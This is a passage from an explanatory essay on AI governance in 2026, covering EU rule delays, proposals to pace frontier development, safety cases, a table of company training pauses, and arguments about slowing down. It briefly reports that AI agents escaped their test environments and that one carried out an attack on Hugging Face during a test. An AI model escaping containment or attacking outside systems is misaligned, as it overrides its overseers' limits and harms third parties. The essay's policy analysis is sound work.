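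Companies do not have to comply yet. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 delayed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The amendment also moved the date for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. Most coding agents are not high-risk systems in this sense, so Article 14 would not cover them even then.

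### Slowing the passage

Each of these approaches takes time to work out, and AI may advance too quickly for that. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He points out that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

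In September 2026 he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

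Evaluators embedded in a company could see how it uses its systems before releasing them, which outsiders normally cannot. This would improve the evidence for granting autonomy, but only if the evaluators can report what they find. METR's researchers at Anthropic could report only part of what they found.

In September, OpenAI proposed that developers have a safety case before they begin frontier training. The idea builds on *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which said developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and counted training as part of development. A safety case written just before a product's release could come too late to prevent an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

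This would go beyond OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published a few months earlier, in May 2026. The framework covers models the company has released, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that result from getting around oversight. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so a safety case at that stage would have to rely on results from earlier models and on evidence that the developer's controls would hold even if the new model were more capable than expected.

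### The 2026 pauses

Companies slowed some of their work in 2026, mostly after their agents had escaped their test environments. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and September reports by the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

| Made public | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
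| August 18 | OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier training run | Until August 28 |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| By September 25 | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| September 28 | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release shelved |

These pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work when it finds a problem, but they do not amount to an industry-wide slowdown. Each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

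A pause in training that does not cover existing products may slow the growth of capability while autonomy keeps increasing, because users can grant more freedom to the models they already have. Anthropic, for example, made auto mode the default in the same month that it announced a pause in some of its training.

### The case against slowing down

A company that pauses alone may fall behind a less careful rival. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares early safety policies from leading AI companies, which set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in such cases in February 2026, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is a reason for companies to slow down together,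 as Amodei proposes, but an agreement would have to include the rivals they worry about.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary when he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Delays by individual companies can work when a company discovers the danger in time and would suffer much of the harm from an accident, but they are less likely to work when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did with Hugging Face.

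The American government also opposed a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI and had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". One drawback of a slowdown is that people would wait longer for any medical or scientific advances that more capable systems bring.

A different objection is that slowing down would expose people to the dangers of partial autonomy for longer. This is a reason not to delay only if the next stage would cause less harm. In the invented example from the first section, partial autonomy caused 16 units of harm a day, and the mature system that followed caused either 1 or 50, depending on its reliability. Each day of delay would add 15 units of harm in the first case and prevent 34 in the second.

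The objection therefore assumes that the later stage will be safer, which is the least certain part of the argument that risk peaks in the middle stage. The objection is also weaker if people use the extra time well. Doubling the length of the middle stage would not increase its total harm if better supervision halved the daily harm, for example by catching 60% of errors instead of 20%. A delay would not have this benefit if it only postponed the next model while supervisors went on approving nearly everything.

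The agreements governments and companies made in the fall of 2026 did not require anyone to slow down. On September 29, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.
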